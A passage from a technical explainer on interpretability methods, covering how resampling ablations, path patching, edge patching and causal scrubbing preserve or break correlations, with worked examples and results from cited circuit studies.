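The experimenters scored the rules by how reproducible their results were. They trained several autoencoders on the same model with different random seeds. In each autoencoder, they ranked features by how much resampling them raised the model's prediction error, using 16 draws per feature, and took the top 50. They counted a top feature as shared if an autoencoder from another seed had a feature with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Top-50 sharing is the average percentage of the 50 that are shared. A low score means the features that look most important are mostly specific to one training run.

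| Model | Marginal | Support-preserving | Position-stratified | All features tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 55.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0% | 27.5% | 42.5% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 65.7% |

In GPT-2, leaving the zeros alone raised top-50 sharing from 4% to 83%, so the two rules must have selected largely different features. Position added only four points. In Pythia-1.4B, position added 15 points, but the most important features were still less reproducible than the average one. In Gemma-2-9B, the rule made no difference to the score. The experimenters tested only a selection of features for every model in the table except GPT-2, so those rows are somewhat less complete.

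The dominant direction described earlier, which the autoencoder rebuilds from dozens of partly cancelling features, probably accounts for most of the jump in GPT-2. The marginal rule often sets one of these features to zero while the others stay active, which disrupts the cancellation much as zero ablation does. Zero ablation gave 5.5% sharing. The support-preserving rule keeps the features active together, so resampling one should do less damage, and that feature should rank lower.

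A further experiment supports this explanation. When the experimenters removed the dominant direction from the activations before training the autoencoder, the three rules gave 77.5%, 85.0% and 89.0% in GPT-2. Most of the gap between the marginal rule and the other two disappeared.

The support-preserving rule is not necessarily the correct one, because it tests only whether a feature's strength matters when it is active, not whether it matters that the feature is active at all. A feature that works like a switch, with much the same value whenever it is on, would look unimportant. High sharing also shows only that the top of a ranking is reproducible, and the ranking can still leave out features that matter.

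### Sources that contain the answer

An experimenter can also match source and base by accident, as Gao and Gao report doing. To test whether their circuit was sufficient, they kept its heads intact at the last position of the prompt and replaced the output of every other head there with its output on another prompt. For convenience, they used the next prompt in the dataset. But the dataset stored each prompt several times in a row with different labels, so the next prompt often contained the same sentences.

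In one set of prompts, the neighbour used a different pair of invented words for the same two classes. Its last sentence therefore had the same class as the base's, and that class is most of what the model needs to find the answer. The replaced heads still carried this information, although the experiment was supposed to remove it. For a circuit of 79 heads in Qwen3-4B-Base, the margin was 0.49 nats higher than in the intact model, as if the rest of the network only lowered it.

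Gao and Gao then took their sources from different prompts with the same pair of labels. The result changed from +0.49 to −0.28 nats relative to the intact margin of 0.55, so the circuit alone kept only about half of the margin. It still did better than a random set of about the same number of heads, which scored −0.65, or no heads at all, which scored −0.69. The circuit clearly contributes something, but the claim that it matched or beat the whole model came from the choice of source. (They later added 110 more heads, and the larger circuit did exceed the intact margin under the corrected test.)

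In another set of prompts, the labels were ordinary words such as "animal" and "food", and the neighbouring prompt had the two labels swapped. The replaced heads therefore supplied evidence for the wrong answer, and the same mistake made circuits look worse. Correcting it raised the scores of circuits in two other models and reversed one conclusion about one of them, SmolLM3-3B. Because the bias can go in either direction, a reader cannot correct for it without knowing how the experimenter paired the prompts.

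Even with the corrected sources, resampled heads outside the circuit can push the model toward the wrong label, because the right answer to the source prompt is the other label about half the time. With word labels, resampling gave margins 0.5 to 0.9 nats lower than mean ablation did, but with invented labels its margins were no lower. Gao and Gao's explanation is that many weak heads outside the circuit can help to produce a familiar word like "animal", while only a few heads can copy an arbitrary one. Resampling the weak heads therefore adds conflicting evidence with word labels but very little with invented ones.

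Sources can also be too different from the base. Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of heads outside an earlier 67-head version of the circuit with their averages over ordinary text instead of over the task prompts. The ordinary-text averages were 2.5 times as far from the heads' actual outputs as the task-prompt averages were. The circuit then did no better than a random set of heads or no heads at all. This was mean ablation, but the choice of dataset raises the same problem for resampling. If the replacement values disrupt the network badly enough, every circuit fails and the test can't be used to compare them.

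### An apparent specialisation

A match between source and base can also make a circuit look specialised for one kind of input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a likely case. In its main task, a model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. All the words in a prompt come from one frequency band, meaning they are about equally common in the model's training text. The source prompt is identical except that five random words from the same band replace the repeated ones.

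The source and base inputs share a frequency band and their first 16 words. Since activations never depend on later positions, every activation at the first 16 positions is the same in both runs. Resampling a connection can therefore change what it carries only at the last five positions. A connection used only at the first 16 positions would look unnecessary, however important it is.

The experimenters used an automatic procedure that removes a connection whenever resampling it barely changes the output. They used it to find a circuit for each of four frequency bands, and one for a mixture of them. They then took the connections that appeared in only one band's circuit, added them to the core that all the circuits shared, and measured accuracy on every band. If these connections did work specific to their own band, they should have helped that band much more than the others. They helped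 it slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, while the general improvement in accuracy ranged from 12 to 76 points across the five models.

The paper attributes this small advantage, mentioned earlier, to the resampling. It was statistically significant in every model. But under zero ablation it shrank to at most 1.2 points and changed sign in two models, and under mean ablation it was not significant in any model.

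One plausible way resampling could create the advantage is through how the procedure chose each circuit, with the removed connections carrying values from random words of one band. When the experimenters tested the circuit on that band, the removed connections again carried values of the same kind, but testing on another band changed both the prompts and the replacement values. The circuit could then do slightly better on its own band because it suited those replacement values, even if the model handled common and rare words in the same way.

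The evidence for an artefact is reasonable but not conclusive. The paper acknowledges that zero ablation compresses the scale of the comparison. In the larger models, where it left accuracy near chance, an advantage of two points could hardly show up. Mean ablation is more informative because the models still worked, but a non-significant result does not prove there was no effect. The paper's main test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, which is about the size of the effect in question. In addition, the circuits consist of connections between whole components, so the study could not detect specialisation at particular token positions or in particular features inside a component.

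A more direct test would vary the two bands separately, for example by testing a circuit on prompts with rare words while the source prompts contain common ones. If the advantage depended on the band of the source prompts and not on the band of the test prompts, resampling would be the cause.

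## What does path patching keep, and what does it split apart?

When an experimenter resamples a whole head, every later component that reads the head's output receives the replacement value. In path patching, the experimenter sends the replacement value only along chosen paths, and the other components that read the head still receive the original. This tests which connection carries a piece of information, while resampling the whole head tests only whether the head matters.

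Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to separate a head's direct effect on a later component from its indirect effects through other heads. They used it to study the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small.

### The procedure

Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether a head $h$ directly influences a later reader $r$, such as the query of a name mover head. The steps are:

1. Run the network on the base input and store all activations.
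2. Run it on the source input and store all activations.
3. Work out what $r$ would compute if $h$ alone had changed. To do this, give $h$ its source value, hold every other head at its base value, and recompute the MLPs and normalisation steps between $h$ and $r$.
4. Run the network on the base input again, set $r$ to the result of step 3, and recompute everything after $r$ as usual.
5. Compare the output with the output from step 1.

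Wang and colleagues made each source sentence by replacing the names in the base sentence with three random, unrelated ones, and averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs. They worked backwards from the output. Patching the direct path to the output from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is layer 9, head 6, counting from zero) caused large drops in logit difference, so they called these the name mover heads. Four earlier heads had a large effect through the name movers' queries, and they called these the S-inhibition heads. In two more rounds, they found the duplicate token and induction heads, and then two heads that attend mainly to the preceding token.

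Holding the other heads at their base values in step 3 matters a great deal in this network, because backup heads take over when name movers are disabled. With their values fixed, the backup heads cannot react, so the name movers' direct contribution is visible.

### One leaf for each path

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Their running example is a network with two blocks, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

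$$A(x) = f_0(x) + x, \qquad G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x)$$

If we write this out in full and give each occurrence of $x$ its own label, we get the treeified network:

$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

The original network has four paths from input to output, and each now has its own copy of the input, or leaf. When all four leaves hold the same $x$, the output is $G(x)$. To patch the path that runs through $f_0$ and then $f_1$, the experimenter only has to change $x_3$ to the source input $x'$:

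$$f_1\big(f_0(x') + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

Patching the whole node $f_0$ changes $x_1$ as well:

$$f_1\big(f_0(x') + x\big) + f_0(x') + x$$

In the second formula $f_0$ has one value, while in the first it has two.

The full tree for a real model is too large to build in practice. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. Across the 12 layers, that gives $26^{12}$ paths, or about $10^{17}$, before separating them by token position. Software avoids building the tree by computing each repeated term once and storing it.

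This works best if all the patched leaves hold the same source input, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend for other reasons too. Suppose $f_0(x) \approx -x$, so that the first block erases the input from the sum. Patching either the block or the direct connection alone leaves a remainder of about $x - x'$ or $x' - x$. Patching both from one source leaves about zero, as in an ordinary run, which fits the intuition that the two paths together do nothing. With a shared source, the patched leaves agree with one another, as do the unpatched ones, and the broken correlations are all between the two groups. (Causal scrubbing also uses the treeified network, but generally with more than one source.)

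### Two values for one component

Whole-node patching breaks a component's correlations with other components, and path patching can also give the component's own output different values along different paths. Suppose a head outputs a signal $h$ that is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, a later component $c$ copies it, and the network outputs the copy minus the original. The network's output is always zero on ordinary runs.

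| Patch | $c$ reads | Output reads directly | Correlation | Mean squared output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $h(x)$ | $h(x)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Whole head | $h(x')$ | $h(x')$ | 1 | 0 |
| Path from head to $c$ | $h(x')$ | $h(x)$ | 0 | 2 |

Both tests are correct, but they measure different things. The head has no overall effect on the output, but $c$ does pass on its signal.

The state in the last row is unnatural in a stronger sense than the mismatched pairs in earlier sections. A sentence outside the dataset might have produced those pairs, but no input can give one head two values, because the original network computes only one. Since $c$ receives a single value of $h$, it may well respond normally. The two values conflict only at the output, where the network combines $h(x)$ with $c$'s response to $h(x')$.

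In Wang and colleagues' version, the MLPs between sender and reader also take two values. Step 3 recomputes them for the reader's input, but in step 4 every other component receives the MLPs' base values.

### A query from one input and keys from another

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the head converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then uses the weights to combine a third set of vectors, the values. Circuit researchers usually treat queries, keys and values as separate inputs. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026), for instance, counts three connections into each head. An experimenter can therefore patch a head's query and leave its keys unchanged.

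For a simple example, suppose an early component marks each word with a signal of $+1$ or $-1$, and the word at position $i$ always repeats the word at an earlier position $j$. A later head forms its query $q$ from the signal at $i$ and its key $k$ from the signal at $j$. Its score for $j$ is $4qk$, and its only alternative has a score of 0. On ordinary runs $q = k$, so the weight on $j$ is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 1} \approx 98\%$$

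Copying the early component's output at both positions from one source keeps the signals matched and the weight at 98%. Patching only the path to the query leaves the signals matched in half of the runs. In the other half, the score is $-4$ and the weight falls to about 2%.

Wang and colleagues created this kind of mixture when they patched all four S-inhibition heads into the name movers' queries. The keys still came from the sentence about Mary and John, but the S-inhibition heads' part of the query came from a sentence with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

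The choice of source determines how unnatural such a mixture is. The keys at "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause cannot depend on who gives the drink, because that comes later in the sentence. If the source is the counterfactual sentence ending in "Mary gave a drink to", those keys are identical in both runs, so the source's query still fits them. If the source is the sentence about Alice and Tom, the query may carry a signal to avoid "Tom", which matches no key in the base sentence.

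An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this. They replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with values from sentences that changed the position of the repeated name, its identity, or both. (They patched the heads' whole output for this, because path patching would have ignored interactions among the name movers.)

| Source's signal about the repeated name | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Same position, same name (unpatched) | 3.55 |
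| Same position, random name | 2.45 |
| Opposite position, same name | −0.99 |
| Opposite position, other name from the base sentence | −3.16 |

The source in the last row is the counterfactual sentence, on which an ordinary run would favour "John" over "Mary" by about 3.55 on average, or −3.55 on the table's scale. Patching moved the result from 3.55 to −3.16, about 95% of the way to the source's answer. At least with this source, the name movers seem to have processed the mixture much as they process an ordinary sentence.

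### The scale of the residual stream

Before a component reads the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by the length of what remains:

$$\mathrm{LN}(r) = \frac{r - \bar r}{\lVert r - \bar r \rVert}$$

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a component's input as a sum of messages from earlier components, so patching two messages adds two changes to the same sum. The changes usually first stop being additive at layer normalisation. Apart from a constant factor and a learned linear step, layer normalisation divides the whole sum by its length, so replacing one term also rescales all the others.

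We can calculate the average change in length. Let $h$ be the patched term and $s$ the sum of all the others, after subtracting the average entry from each vector. If the experimenter draws the source independently from the same dataset,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert s(x) + h(x') \rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert s(x) + h(x) \rVert^2 = -2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\operatorname{Cov}(s,h)$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the covariances between matching entries of the two vectors. If the head usually cancels part of the stream, this sum is negative and patching makes the stream longer. For example, if the mean squared lengths of $s$ and $h$ are 64 and 36 and the trace is $-24$, the mean squared length of their sum is $64 + 36 - 48 = 52$ on ordinary runs and $64 + 36 = 100$ on patched runs. The typical length rises from 7.2 to 10, so every other signal is about 28% weaker after normalisation.

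Whole-node patching changes the normalisation scale at every later reader, while path patching changes it only at the chosen reader and the components downstream of it. Another head's unpatched output can therefore reach the patched reader at 72% of its usual strength and a neighbouring reader at full strength. The experimenter could hold the scale at its base value, but the patched reader would then receive a vector of unusual length.

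### From a search method to a measurement

Wang and colleagues patched paths they suspected were important and looked for a change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reversed this. In their test, a hypothesis lists the important paths, which keep the base input, and all other paths receive the source input. The hypothesis predicts that the output $G_H(x,x')$ will match the ordinary output $G(x)$. For a measure of difference $\delta$, such as the absolute difference in loss (the model's prediction error), they define the average unexplained effect as

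$$\mathrm{AUE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x),\,G_H(x,x')\big)\big]$$

The proportion explained is $1 - \mathrm{AUE}/\mathrm{AUE}_0$, where $\mathrm{AUE}_0$ is the error of a baseline hypothesis. It is 100% if the patched network gives the same loss as the original on every example, and 0% if the hypothesis has the same error as the baseline.

They first applied this to induction, the tendency to continue a sequence as it continued before. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can predict "athan" because "athan" followed "N" earlier. In the standard explanation, a previous token head records at "athan" that "N" came before it. An induction head in a later layer then uses that record to attend to "athan" and copy it.

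The experimenters trained a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. They identified head 0.0 as a previous token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads by looking at where the heads attended. Their data were the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web documents that the model had not seen in training. Their baseline hypothesis was that no path through the two induction heads mattered.

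The initial hypothesis was that the induction heads' queries and values came directly from the token at the relevant position, and their keys came from the previous-token head. Testing one part of this hypothesis meant giving the same layer-0 head's output different values on different paths. The test of the query claim, for example, sent these heads' source values to the induction heads' queries and their base values to the induction heads' keys. The second version of the hypothesis let every layer-0 head contribute, but only with information from the relevant token.

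| Hypothesis | Value | Query | Key | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Layer-0 heads added, relevant token only | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

The three initial claims left 36%, 51% and 47% unexplained. These add up to 134%, but the combined hypothesis left only 72% unexplained, so the errors must overlap.

To test the second version, the experimenters had to compute the query on a spliced text, with the last token from the base document and all the others from the source document. This loses some of the original appeal of resampling, because the resulting query is not a value from any real document.

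Some heads combined information from several recent tokens, and allowing for a window of three raised the combined score to 55.2%. The experimenters then looked at individual tokens and found that head 1.5 also made words that had already appeared more likely, whatever came before them. They named this parroting. On tokens where induction helps, the error was 0.219 against a baseline of 0.907, so the hypothesis explained about 76%. On repeated, less common words it explained only about 46%. Adding the paths that parroting needs gave a final score of 73.5%.

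This is a substantial improvement on 28.2%. The main lesson, that the simple account of induction left out much of what these heads do, seems sound, but the exact percentages are less certain. The paper gives the baseline error on the full dataset as 0.702 in one place and 0.432 in another, and neither figure yields 55.2% with the reported error of 0.244. Some of the remaining error could come from the mixed states, not just from missing paths.

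The second experiment used GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, with prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number from 0 to 100. The models usually continue with a somewhat larger number. For each head in turn, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues sent the source prompt, with a different number, along every path through that head and measured the change over 100 pairs of prompts. They compared this with zero ablation and with adding noise to the input.

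Patching with another number picked out fewer heads than noise did, and two heads in GPT-2 small help explain why. The model normally continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Patching noise through head 5.6 reduced this to 82.5%, and through head 6.1 to 83.9%, while patching a different number left it at 88.0% and 88.3% respectively. The experimenters speculated that these heads detect that a number is present, whichever number it is. When they patched a different number through all the heads together, the model still produced a number 88.1% of the time, compared with 26.9% under noise, although its choice of number changed a great deal.

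These results are a good argument for using real prompts instead of noise, but they provide little evidence about split components. The tests of individual heads patched every path through the head, so each head had only one value, as in whole-node patching.

### Edges in circuit discovery

*APP* (2025) describes path patching as one of the most widely used techniques for finding circuits. Most automated methods apply it to one edge at a time. For example, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the 2023 method ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, replacing what each edge carries and removing the edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold.

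Because a reader's input is a sum, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso make the replacement by subtracting the sender's base value and adding its source value at that reader only. If we count a head's query, key and value inputs separately, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which is far more manageable than $10^{17}$ paths.

However, an edge is not a single path. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, point out that once an edge has changed its reader, the reader's new output spreads to everything downstream. The edge's score therefore includes the effects of many paths. Their method isolates a single path by passing on only the change at each step. If a component $b$ normally receives $x_b$ and its input from the path changes by $\Delta m_a$, it passes on

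$$\Delta m_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

Only the next component on the path receives this change. The effect is the same as changing one leaf of the treeified network, and it splits more components than edge patching does:

| What the experimenter patches | Components with two values | Components whose value changes for all readers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole node $h$ | None | $h$ and those downstream of it |
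| Edge from $h$ to $r$ | $h$ | $r$ and those downstream of it |
| One path through $h$ and $r$ | All components on the path | None before the output |

So the most precise test leaves most of the base run intact, but it also creates the most disagreements within components.

It is not yet clear whether the extra precision produces better circuits. On the Mary-and-John task, Brunello and colleagues recovered 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. They also entered their method in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison of circuit-finding methods. On its measure of circuit performance, where higher is better, isolated paths scored 2.24 in GPT-2 and ordinary edge patching scored 2.30. In Qwen-2.5, a larger model, the scores were 0.35 and 1.21. Brunello and colleagues suspect their search found too few edges in Qwen-2.5. The benchmark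 also requires a score for each edge, so they had to add up the scores of all the paths through each one, which discards much of the information their method was designed to find.

Even edge patching is slow across a large dataset, and *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) notes that researchers commonly use approximations instead. The simplest multiplies the change in what an edge carries by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes in the receiving component's input. It takes little compute because it never runs the network with values mixed from two inputs, but it misses any effect that appears only when a nonlinear component receives such a mix.

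## What does causal scrubbing keep, and what does it randomise?

In the path-patching tests described above, the paths that matter under the hypothesis keep the base input, and only the other paths receive a source input. Causal scrubbing also replaces the activations on the important paths. Each is swapped for one that should mean the same thing under the hypothesis, so almost every value in the final run comes from some other input. Redwood Research published the method in December 2022, aiming to derive the whole test from a precise statement of the hypothesis so that experimenters no longer have to choose each ablation by hand.

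### The three parts of a hypothesis

The behaviour to explain is an average over a dataset, usually the network's average loss. A hypothesis about it has three parts:

- $G$ is a computational graph of the network, in its original or a rewritten form. It normally includes the loss calculation as the last node.
- $I$ is the interpretation graph, a much smaller graph whose nodes compute human-readable features of the input.
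- $c$ is a correspondence that assigns each node of $I$ to its own node of $G$. Wherever one feature feeds into another in $I$, the matching nodes of $G$ must have the same connection.

Redwood illustrates this with a network that takes three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and predicts a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C read the numbers, and node D reads A, B and C. In the interpretation, $A'$ is whether $z_1$ exceeds 3, $B'$ is whether $z_2$ exceeds 3, and $D'$ is whether at least one of them does. Node C and the number $z_3$ have no counterpart in the interpretation, so under the hypothesis they make no difference to the loss. (If $D'$ disagrees with the label on some inputs, the hypothesis predicts that the network gets those inputs wrong.)

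The correspondence pairs A with $A'$, but it doesn't specify how A encodes $A'$, such as which vector stands for "true". Causal scrubbing tests the weaker claim that any two inputs with the same value of $A'$ produce interchangeable activations at A. Redwood considers this enough for a meaningful test, although the test can't rule out every wrong hypothesis.

Swapping A's activation for its value on any input with the same $A'$ should then be harmless, as should swapping C's activation for its value on any input. Redwood describes a hypothesis as an "intervention blacklist", because every swap it doesn't rule out is allowed. Causal scrubbing makes as many of the allowed swaps as possible in a single run.

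### The recursive algorithm

The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the inputs. It gives each important node its own input from the dataset, called the node's datum. The output node's datum is the reference input, which is a random draw from the dataset. For any node $n$ with datum $x$, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each important input $p$ of $n$, it draws a new datum at random from all the inputs that agree with $x$ on the feature matching $p$. It then repeats the whole procedure at $p$ to get an activation.
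2. It draws one more input, this time from the whole dataset, and gives all the unimportant inputs of $n$ their activations on it.
3. It computes $n$ from these activations.

Suppose the reference input is $(5, 6, 7)$ and its label is "true". One run might go like this:

- The output node needs an activation for D. Since $D'$ is true for the reference input, D's datum can be any input with $D'$ true, such as $(8, 0, 4)$.
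- A and B are D's important inputs. On $(8, 0, 4)$, $A'$ is true and $B'$ is false. A's datum must have $A'$ true, for instance $(4, 1, 9)$, and B's must have $B'$ false, for instance $(2, 3, 5)$.
- C is unimportant, so it takes its value on a random input, say $(1, 7, 2)$.
- Only $z_1$ matters to A. A keeps $z_1 = 4$ from its datum and takes the other two numbers from a random input, say $(9, 5, 0)$. It therefore runs on $(4, 5, 0)$.
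- Only $z_2$ matters to B. It keeps $z_2 = 3$ and takes the rest from another random input, say $(6, 2, 8)$, so it runs on $(6, 3, 8)$.

The network computes D from these activations, and the experimenter compares the result with the reference label. Under the hypothesis, D should still be true because A has a number above 3, although none of the values that reach D come from $(5, 6, 7)$. $B'$ has also changed from true to false, which the hypothesis permits because $B'$ affects the output only through $D'$.

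The experimenter repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss. If the hypothesis is about right, the average should be close to the intact network's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{scrubbed}} \approx \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[f(x)]$$

Here $f$ is the loss, or whatever else the experimenter wants to explain. The small example combines values from five inputs, and larger hypotheses combine many more. Redwood also studied a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Its most detailed hypothesis about that model used up to 51 inputs in a single run. Two heads used four inputs each, a third used 42 (one for each position in the string), and everything else shared the last one.

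### One source for the unimportant inputs of a node

The example took its unimportant values from three random inputs, one each at D, A and B. This follows Redwood's default, so $z_2$ and $z_3$ come from the same input at A, but different nodes use separate inputs. Since $z_3$ is unimportant to both A and B, it equals 0 at A and 8 at B in the same run.

By default, causal scrubbing takes all of a node's unimportant inputs from one real run, so they keep all their correlations with one another. They lose their correlations with the node's important inputs and with the unimportant inputs of every other node.

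Sharing a source within a node makes the result depend less on how the experimenter draws the graph. Different nodes get separate sources because of an idea for stricter testing, in which an adversary tries to discredit a hypothesis by adding details to it. Redwood Research wants both sides to be able to request that certain activations share a source, which is easiest if the activations start with separate sources.

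*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents a general theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one, and restates causal scrubbing in those terms. Its version draws a fresh source for every unimportant connection and continues to scrub behind unimportant components, so a head that doesn't matter may compute its output from several unrelated inputs. In Redwood's version, an unimportant head's output always comes from one real run. Two groups using different versions could therefore scrub the same network under the same hypothesis and break different correlations.

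### What survives at each node

Redwood's appendix proves exactly which relationships causal scrubbing preserves. The proof uses the treeified form of both graphs, in which each path from input to output has its own copies of the nodes. It covers the unimportant parts of the network by giving them a dummy feature with the same value on every input, so any input counts as a match.

**Lemma 1.** *For every node of the treeified interpretation, the features that feed into it have the same joint distribution in scrubbed runs as in ordinary runs.*

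(The published post has "product distribution" in the statement of the lemma, which would mean that the features become independent. An earlier draft by Chan and colleagues has "joint distribution", and that is what the proof establishes.)

The proof begins by showing that every node's datum is, taken alone, an ordinary draw from the dataset. This is true of the output node, whose datum is the random reference input. Suppose it is also true of some node $n$, and let $p$ be one of its important inputs. Divide the dataset into groups according to the value of the feature at $p$. The datum of $n$ falls in group $g$ with probability $P(g)$, and the algorithm then picks a particular input $d$ from that group with probability $P(d)/P(g)$. The chance that $d$ becomes the datum of $p$ is therefore

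$$P(g) \times \frac{P(d)}{P(g)} = P(d)$$

which is its usual probability. The same argument then applies to the inputs of $p$, and so on back through the graph.

Each new datum agrees with the datum of $n$ on the relevant feature, so the features entering $n$ all have the values they would have on that datum. In the worked example, D received $A'$ true and $B'$ false, which are the values for its datum $(8, 0, 4)$. The activations entering a node come from several inputs, but their combination of features is always one that a single input in the dataset produces, and it occurs as often as it does in the dataset.

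### Everything else is as random as possible

Lemma 1 leaves open whether scrubbing preserves anything more. The appendix's second result shows that it doesn't.

**Theorem 2.** *Of all the distributions over the inputs to the treeified network that satisfy Lemma 1, causal scrubbing produces the one with the highest entropy.*

Any additional correlation between the inputs would reduce the entropy, so scrubbing keeps only the relationships in Lemma 1 and those that follow from them.

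The proof also works back from the output. At each stage, it considers a set of features that together separate the output from the inputs, so that every path passes through one of them. It then takes one feature $v$ from the set and replaces it with the features $w$ from which the interpretation computes $v$. If $r$ stands for the rest of the set, then

$$H(w, r) = H(v, r) + H(w) - H(v) - I(w; r \mid v)$$

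Lemma 1 fixes $H(w)$ and $H(v)$. The only other new term is $I(w; r \mid v)$, the information that $w$ and $r$ share beyond what $v$ accounts for. It cannot be negative, so the entropy is highest when it is zero. Scrubbing makes it zero because the algorithm draws $w$ independently of $r$ once $v$ is fixed. Each step therefore maximises the entropy, and so does the whole procedure. The maximising distribution is unique, at least when the number of possible inputs is finite, because entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear.

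Adding up the steps gives a formula for the total entropy, where $u$ ranges over the nodes of the treeified interpretation:

$$H_{\text{scrubbed}} = H(\text{output}) + \sum_u \big[H(\text{features into } u) - H(\text{feature out of } u)\big]$$

The bracket measures how much information a node discards. A node that reduces a number to "above 3 or not" discards a lot, so scrubbing can randomise a lot upstream of it. If a node discards nothing, its output feature determines its input features, so scrubbing has nothing to randomise at that step.

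### An example with two equal numbers

In this example, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are always equal across the dataset, and their shared value is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. The features $A'$, $B'$ and $D'$ are the same as before, but there is no C or $z_3$, and D is the output. A reads only $z_1$, and B reads only $z_2$.

If the reference input is $(5, 5)$, both $A'$ and $B'$ are true. The algorithm draws a datum for A from $(4, 4)$, $(5, 5)$ and $(6, 6)$, and separately draws one for B from the same three, so A might receive 4 while B receives 6. The features $A'$ and $B'$ still agree in every run, as Lemma 1 requires, but the numbers are equal only when the two draws coincide, which happens one time in three.

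Under fully independent resampling, A and B each take their number from a separate random input, without any matching:

| | $A'$ and $B'$ agree | $z_1 = z_2$ | Correlation of $z_1$ and $z_2$ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | Always | Always | 1 | 2.58 bits |
| Causal scrubbing | Always | 1 in 3 | 0.77 | 4.17 bits |
| Independent resampling | 1 in 2 | 1 in 6 | 0 | 5.17 bits |

In ordinary runs, one number determines the other, so the entropy is $\log_2 6 \approx 2.585$ bits. For scrubbed runs, we can use the formula. The output $D'$ has an entropy of 1 bit. Node D discards nothing, because $A'$ and $B'$ both equal $D'$ on this dataset. A and B each reduce a number with 2.585 bits to a single bit, so they discard 1.585 bits each:

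$$1 + 0 + 1.585 + 1.585 = 4.17$$

With independent resampling, the entropy is twice 2.585, or 5.17 bits. The one-bit difference is the agreement between $A'$ and $B'$, which is the only part of the relationship between the two numbers that scrubbing preserves. This agreement keeps most of their correlation because low numbers still go with low numbers and high with high, as when a source matches the base on a shared feature.

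How much correlation survives depends on how detailed the hypothesis is. A coarser interpretation could have a single node that computes $D'$ from both numbers. Then $z_1$ and $z_2$ would enter the same node, so scrubbing would preserve their joint distribution (by Lemma 1) and they would always be equal. Splitting the calculation into $A'$ and $B'$ is a stronger claim about how the network works, and scrubbing tests it by breaking more of the correlation.

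### The features keep their joint distribution, but the activations may not

Lemma 1's guarantee applies only to the features in the interpretation graph, not to the network's activations, which usually contain more information than those features.

Suppose A outputs $z_1 - 3.5$ and B outputs $z_2 - 3.5$, and the network outputs "true" if their sum is positive. In ordinary runs the two activations are always equal, so only six pairs occur. Scrubbed runs produce 18 equally likely pairs, 12 of which never occur in ordinary runs. If the network also had a unit that fired whenever A and B differed, it would never fire in ordinary runs but would fire in two-thirds of scrubbed runs, even though $A'$ and $B'$ agree in all of them.

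In the network without that unit, the unfamiliar pairs don't change the answer in any scrubbed run, because two numbers above 3 always add up to more than 7 and two numbers of 3 or less never do. This is a fact about this particular network and doesn't follow from the lemma.

If each activation depended only on its feature, the lemma would cover activations too. A could then take just two values, one for "true" and one for "false", and every combination of activations entering a node would be one that ordinarily occurs. But Redwood's method lets activations carry any amount of extra information, as long as it doesn't affect the behaviour, and scrubbing breaks the correlations in that extra information.

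A plain resampling ablation copies every replacement value from a real run, but causal scrubbing does this only for the unimportant activations. It recomputes each important activation from inputs that it has already scrubbed. In the first example, A ran on $(4, 5, 0)$, which may not be in the dataset, and D then ran on the result. In a deep hypothesis, activations computed from mixed inputs are themselves mixed again, so even a single activation may have a value that no real input produces.

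How much this happens depends partly on whether the hypothesis is correct. If A ignores $z_2$ and $z_3$, then its activation on $(4, 5, 0)$ is the same as on its datum $(4, 1, 9)$. If it doesn't, the activation may be unnatural, and the change in loss will reflect both the missing information and the network's response to an unfamiliar value.

### One feature can take two values

Lemma 1 applies to each node separately, and in a treeified graph the same feature can appear at several nodes. Suppose a component passes an integer $z$ to two nodes, and $z$ is equally likely to be any value from 1 to 6. One node checks whether $z$ is even, and the other checks whether it exceeds 3. A final node takes both results as input.

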